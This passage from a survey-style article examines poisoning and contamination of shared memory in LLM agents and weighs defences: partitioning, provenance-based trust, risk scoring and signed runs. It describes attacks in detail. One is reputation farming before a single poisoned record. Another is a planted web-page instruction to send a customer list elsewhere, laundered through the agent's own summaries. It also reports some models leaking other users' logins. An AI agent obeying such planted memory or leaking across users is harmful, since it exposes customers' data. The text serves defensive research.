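A contributor can earn a good reputation honestly and then use it for a single attack. Suppose a shared memory scores each contributor as the number of confirmed records plus one, divided by the total number of records plus two. After contributing 48 useful, confirmed records, Mallory has a score of 49/50, or 98%. Mallory's 49th record causes an agent to send customer data to a stranger, but the score falls only to 49/51, or 96%. An honest newcomer with five confirmed records and no bad ones has a score of only 86%.

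Resnick and Sami's influence limiter has the same weakness, but it at least measures help and harm in one unit, prediction error. Agent memory has no such common unit, since no amount of advice about version numbers would make up for one leak of customer data.

A count of confirmations is also easier to inflate than the influence limiter's reputations, because it rewards people for repeating what is already known. Mallory could have a language model turn public documentation into 48 correct tips, and agents would confirm them because they work. A stricter system would give credit only for records that improved a result, but it would have to run some tasks both with and without the record to measure the improvement.

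PerMIT avoids the problem by not rewarding past accuracy. The number $f$ includes every identity the attacker ever controls, so years of good behaviour give those identities no more power than the bound already allows. The drawback is that an expert who has been right for years has no more say than a newcomer whose identity carries the same weight. Another option is to use reputation only to decide which records reviewers see first, while still requiring the same approval for anything dangerous.

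### Identities, reviewers and feedback

The recommender methods needed identities that were hard to multiply, many people who knew about the same items, or users who later reported whether the advice had been good. Their successors have different combinations of these needs:

| Method | Limit on the attacker | People or records needed | Later feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMSR | Few planted records per question | About 20 retrieved records, several of which support the right answer | Not needed |
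| PerMIT | Fewer identities than the quorum, over the system's whole life | 10 endorsers, and up to 31 more users for a dispute | Not needed for promotion, but a later rejection suspends a record |
| cq | Organisations that are real and separate | Confirmations from several organisations, and a human reviewer | Essential |

A company can meet the first requirement fairly easily by tying each identity to an employee's account, but a public service usually can't. Jiang and colleagues state that if anyone can obtain identities freely, $f$ has no finite value and the shared tier's guarantees no longer hold. The second requirement is harder for a small company, where only one person may understand a record, than for a public service, where thousands of users may need the same one. The teams that can best control identities therefore often have too few reviewers.

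None of these methods checks whether a record that suits its reviewers will suit everyone else. PerMIT's proof assumes that a shared record does not depend on context, and leaves the publisher and the reviewers to judge whether that is true. For example, ten honest people in a billing department could approve their own definition of "last year". Requiring endorsements from a second department might reveal the disagreement, but only if somebody there needs the record and notices that its definition differs from theirs.

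## Separating users, tracking origin and checking claims

An operator with too few reviewers to rely on votes or endorsements can instead keep a memory record from reaching other users, limit the actions it can authorise, or check the claims in it. Recommender researchers had little reason to study these defences, because ratings are opinions and are useful only when combined across users.

### Private stores and permission rules

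AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing an agent's memory along the boundaries that matter for the work, such as session, user, group or tenant (one customer organisation). Each partition has an address, and the software fills in part of it from the current session, so an agent serving Alice looks in Alice's store. If the agent tries an address outside its allowed range, a separate permission system refuses access. Developers can still create a shared partition, such as one for product information that every support agent needs, but they have to do so deliberately.

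Partitioning memory by user stops both hostile records and benign contamination from other users, because the agent never sees other users' records. In their study of stored logins, So and colleagues tested 54 ways of writing, storing and searching the notes. Between 28.9% and 99.6% of the required apps came with another user's login, and only separate stores prevented this entirely. Partitioning does not stop an email from poisoning the recipient's store. A partition shared by a team also does not protect against a malicious colleague, or an honest one who uses a phrase such as "last year" to mean something different.

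Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, propose a finer rule. Users can keep some records private and share others. Each record lists the agents that helped to create it and the resources, such as databases, that they used. When user $u$ works through agent $a$ at time $t$, the agent may read only

$$M(u,a,t)=\{\,m : A(m)\subseteq A(u,t)\ \text{and}\ R(m)\subseteq R(a,t)\,\}$$

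Here $A(m)$ and $R(m)$ are the agents and resources behind record $m$, $A(u,t)$ is the set of agents that the user may use, and $R(a,t)$ is the set of resources that the agent may use. For example, an agent with access only to the sales database cannot read a record that draws on both sales and payroll. It can read the record once it gains access to payroll, and can no longer read it if it loses that access.

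This rule protects confidential information, but it does not ensure that a record is correct or suits the reader. In the hospital example from Yang and colleagues, users B and C use the same agent and database, so C's agent may read both B's definition of "last year" and a record that Mallory planted there.

*Authorization Before Context* (2026) applies a stricter test, in which software gives the model an item only if its current audience already had it. A leak would then require a software fault, not just a model error. But the rule would also keep a lesson the agent learned while working with Alice from reaching Bob, which defeats most of the purpose of sharing memory.

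### Operations that bypass the filter

A permission rule protects users only if every operation applies it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that searching by similarity alone does not apply such rules, so a customer-support agent may retrieve billing notes meant for the finance department. Developers can also wrongly assume that a search filters by an identifier because it accepts one. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing* warns that one of the company's message searches accepts a session identifier but does not use it to restrict the results.

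Maintenance can break the separation too. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a process that suppressed the less important record in each pair of near-duplicates without checking who owned them. One tenant could therefore suppress another's records by writing similar ones with higher importance scores. The effect resembles a nuke attack on a recommender, although it could also happen by accident. The corrected process suppresses duplicates only when they belong to the same agent.

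Filtering data after the model has read it may be too late. In examples from *GateMem* (2026), some systems withheld a protected medical chart but revealed its type in their replies. Systems that used access policies during retrieval sometimes refused authorised people.

Related records can also reveal a fact that the operator has withheld. In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether deleted facts could be recovered. Direct questions recovered them less than 1% of the time, but a model could still infer 18.3% of them from the user's remaining text and 12.0% from images attached to other facts. For example, it inferred one user's preference for diving in warm tropical waters from photographs of a dive watch, a coral reef and a coastline. The study tested deletion rather than access rules and used one person's data at a time, so it does not measure leaks between users, but it suggests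 that hiding one record may not hide the information in it.

### The benefit that separation gives up

The ShareMem experiments by Hu and colleagues indicate how much users lose by keeping their experience separate. The table gives Qwen's results as the percentage of steps or tasks completed on the first two benchmarks and as a score out of 100 on the third.

| Memory available | Mind2Web | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
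|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| The user's own | 43.1 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| The user's own plus shared experience | 47.2 | 29.1 | 69.3 |

The user's own memory accounted for about 60% of the total improvement on Mind2Web, 90% on VitaBench and 96% on MemoryCode. An operator who separates users completely therefore keeps most of the benefit of memory in these tests, especially for tasks that depend on personal preferences.

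Sharing can save more work than these scores suggest. Rezazadeh and colleagues simulated five users asking questions about six news archives. When half of the questions overlapped, shared memory reduced the number of calls to the archives and other tools by up to 61%, with similar accuracy. In *PiSAs* (2026), a hybrid of private and shared memory raised task completeness from 58.9% to 65.5%, but it also raised the rate at which information became visible to the wrong party from 11.0% to 36.5%. With private memory alone, that rate was 10.1%.

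Collaborative filtering does not work without other users' ratings. If Alice's ratings were the only ones in her partition, the nearest-neighbour formula would have no neighbours to use. The system could only predict her own average of 4 for every item she had not rated, so it could not rank them. A shop would have to use another method, such as comparing product descriptions. An agent without other people's records can still use the model's general knowledge, its tools and the user's own history.

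### Warning a model and enforcing a rule

An operator who wants to share memory could label each record and let the model decide how far to trust it. In tests at the software company Arcade.dev, a warning that stored context came from another agent reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* calls this "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary".

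The second half of that judgment follows from repeated use, because an attacker may need only one failure. If a warned agent fails a third of the time, and each use is independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten uses is $1-(2/3)^{10}$, or about 98%.

The effect of a warning also varies with the model. In one test, So and colleagues put the owner's name at the end of each login record and added a caution that earlier sessions had sometimes served other users. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol never used the wrong person's login in 35 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5 did in 16 and gpt-oss-120b in 23. Naming the owner at the start of the line worked much better, as described earlier, but the model still had to act on the information. A permission check outside the model gives the same answer whichever model the operator uses.

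Labels are still useful, because many records do not need a strict rule. An agent can safely use a doubtful note as a hint about where to look for a bug, but it should not change a live system based on that note without further evidence. The Foundation's article recommends assigning risk by how the agent will use a memory, which requires software that tracks where the memory came from.

### How summaries and merges launder a record

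Recording the origin of a web page is easy, but agents rarely keep the page itself. In an example from Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, a page says to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent summarises the page in its own words and saves the note. Weeks later, the note looks like the agent's own knowledge, and the agent may obey it. Louck calls this laundering, and identifies three ways it can happen:

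- The agent paraphrases untrusted material, and the new note has no link to the source.
- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied, and the agent treats the text as the tool's own.
- The attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that it appears to have independent support.

When shared memories are merged, a guideline that absorbs an attacker's exception looks like the work of the whole team. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a summariser can also turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact, even when nobody is dishonest. The survey describes an experiment in which agents learned new skills from harmful ones. Removing only the original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing the skills learned from them recovered more.

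### Authority that depends on origin

Louck's system, TMA-NM, labels each record when the agent stores it. The label depends on the channel through which the text arrived, regardless of any claims in the text about itself. Text from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action such as a payment. The agent's own notes can only inform its answers. Untrusted outside text has no authority, although the agent may quote it with its source.

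To prevent laundering, a new record inherits the lowest level of trust among everything that went into it:

$$\text{trust}(m)=\min_{i}\ \text{trust}(s_i)$$

where $s_1, s_2,\dots$ are the sources of record $m$. A summary of an untrusted page therefore stays untrusted however harmless it reads. The same rule applies to a trusted tool's output if untrusted text went into the tool.

An agent may still take a consequential action based on an untrusted record if at least two independent trusted sources, such as a company register and a bank, confirm the important detail. Copies of the same web page do not count as confirmation. Without confirmation, the user can approve that exact action once, much as PerMIT asks its users to approve an exact text.

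Louck tested this design with eight models. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking what each record came from, with links that laundering can break | 0% | 47% |
| Controls that assume stored memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

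TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. When Louck removed the confirmation option in a related test, task success fell from 96% to 77%, so a system that distrusted all outside material would have been much less useful. A language-model judge used as a content filter missed 25.9% of laundered attacks when tuned to let all legitimate actions through, and it stopped every attack only when tuned to block everything.

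These results depend on correct labels and apply only to consequential actions, such as payments, not to the agent's answers. A planted record can therefore still make the agent give a doctor the wrong patient's data, and TMA-NM would not stop user C from getting B's count. It defends against hostile actions, but not against benign contamination or every kind of poisoning.

Louck also does not cover attacks through memory shared between agents. An operator extending the system to a shared memory would have to decide who counts as "the user". If every employee's text could authorise actions for everybody else, Mallory's records would have full authority. If other employees' text counted as untrusted, the untrusted label would spread quickly. For example, if 5% of records were untrusted and the agent merged ten at random into each guideline, about 40% of the guidelines would contain at least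 one untrusted source and lose their authority.

### Checking a record each time it moves

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a record whenever an agent writes it, retrieves it, promotes it from private to shared memory, or reuses it from another agent. Each of these events forms what the researchers call a memory link. The system checks all four because a poisoned record may sit unused in one agent's store for a long time before it spreads.

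The system calculates a risk score from eight signals, each between 0 and 1:

$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{8}w_k r_k,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{8}w_k=1$$

The signals include the record's source, signs that it has passed between agents, and phrases that tell the reader which answer to give. A score of 0.48 blocks retrieval, and 0.34 blocks promotion to shared memory. The first two signals have a combined weight of 0.44, so on their own they can block promotion but not retrieval. Reaching 0.48 also requires something suspicious in the text or in how the record matches the request. Other rules can block records with lower scores.

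In a simplified AppWorld test, Xiong and colleagues compared all four checks, which can catch poison before it spreads, with a filter that used the same scoring only at retrieval. Averaged over four ways of connecting the agents, the full system raised the rate of successful defence from 65.0% to 88.4% and reduced the rate of attacks that did damage through retrieved records from 21.6% to 0.1%.

The evidence applies only to hostile poisoning by an attacker who does not know about the system and so has no reason to avoid the fixed phrases the system checks for. The researchers also updated each record's trust score using the benchmark's correct answers, which an operator would not have. In ordinary use, B's definition would pass the checks because it comes from a real colleague and works for B. If C accepted the wrong count, the system might record another success and raise the definition's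 trust score.

### Signed runs as evidence

In the shared repositories that Li, Chen and Li (2026), in *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks*, set out to protect, a model turns records of many agents' past runs into reusable workflows. The researchers require each agent to sign its runs cryptographically, so that anyone can check which agent submitted a run and whether somebody has changed it since. An agent that downloads a workflow also downloads some of the signed runs behind it. Before it takes a step, a language model compares that step with the runs and calculates the share that support it:

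$$\alpha=\frac{\text{number of runs consistent with the step}}{\text{number of runs checked}}$$

The agent accepts the step only if $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold and the order of operations matches. This addresses laundering directly, because the agent no longer has to trust the merged workflow. Even an attacker who controls the whole repository cannot alter a signed run without invalidating its signature.

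Without protection, altered workflows reduced agents' accuracy by up to 73 percentage points. The defence detected 79.97% of the attacks, but it assumes that most of the runs behind any workflow are honest.

That assumption may fail for rare cases. To save time, an agent downloads only the runs that match the branch of the workflow it is following. Suppose five honest runs test the software before every release, and Mallory's run skips the tests when only the settings have changed. Only one of the six runs supports the exception. But if Mallory's is the only run that covers a change to the settings, it could be the only evidence the agent downloads for that branch, and $\alpha$ would be 1.

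A signature proves who submitted a run, but not that the run was sensible. Mallory can sign a false run, and B can sign an honest run that uses B's own definition. Signing therefore helps against hostile changes after submission, and comparing runs helps against a dishonest minority. Neither stops benign contamination when the first user's run is real and internally consistent. The tamper-detecting codes that AWS recommends for individual records have the same limit.

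### Checking a claim against the code

Unlike a rating, a claim about code can often be checked. Before Copilot's agents use a stored fact, they read the lines of code it cites. GitHub instructs them to store a corrected version if the lines on the current branch contradict the fact, and to store the fact again with a new date if the lines support it and the fact is useful.

GitHub tested this by planting facts that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case, but it does not say how many cases it ran. In a separate test, engineers filled the memory with an unusually large share of facts from abandoned work. Copilot's code reviews still improved with memory, by 3% in precision and 4% in recall. The check can therefore stop hostile falsehoods, honest mistakes and facts that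 have become outdated.

The planted facts were probably the easiest kind to catch, because both the claim and its citation were wrong. Mallory could instead cite three real functions that happen to skip a security check and conclude that the project skips it on purpose. Someone with permission to change the code could also add a misleading comment and cite that. The check on stored facts is also an instruction to a model, with no separate software to enforce it, so its reliability depends on the agent following it. Repository owners can also review and delete stored facts, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

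### Records with nothing to check against

Even GitHub's example is only partly checkable. According to the record, three version numbers must match, but an agent reading the cited lines can confirm only that they currently do. If a developer later updates just one of them, the code will contradict the record, and this time the code will be wrong. An agent that always trusted the code would then change the record when it was needed to catch the error. To avoid this, the agent has to tell a rule from an observation, and a few lines of code may not contain enough information for that.

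Other claims can be checked in principle, but testing them is difficult or risky. An agent could make a trial call to find out whether a payment service reports errors with a success code, but it should not restart a hospital's server to find out whether its stored restart instructions work. For a claim about an outage last month, there may be no record outside the memory to check it against. By contrast, the false link in a MINJA attack should be easy to test if the agent can consult a register of which file belongs to which patient.

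Definitions and preferences are the hardest claims to check. Nothing in the hospital's database shows what C means by "last year", and cleaning the record before storage does not resolve that question. If the hospital has a written reporting policy, the agent can cite it and check the definition against it, as Copilot does with code. Without a policy, the agent can no more verify the definition than a recommender system can verify a film rating.

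Copilot treats the two kinds of memory differently for this reason. GitHub's documentation says that Copilot uses only repository facts that it has validated, while for personal preferences it uses its "best judgment" about whether they still apply. Copilot also deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days, but successful use can restart that period, so a wrong preference that Copilot keeps applying may survive.
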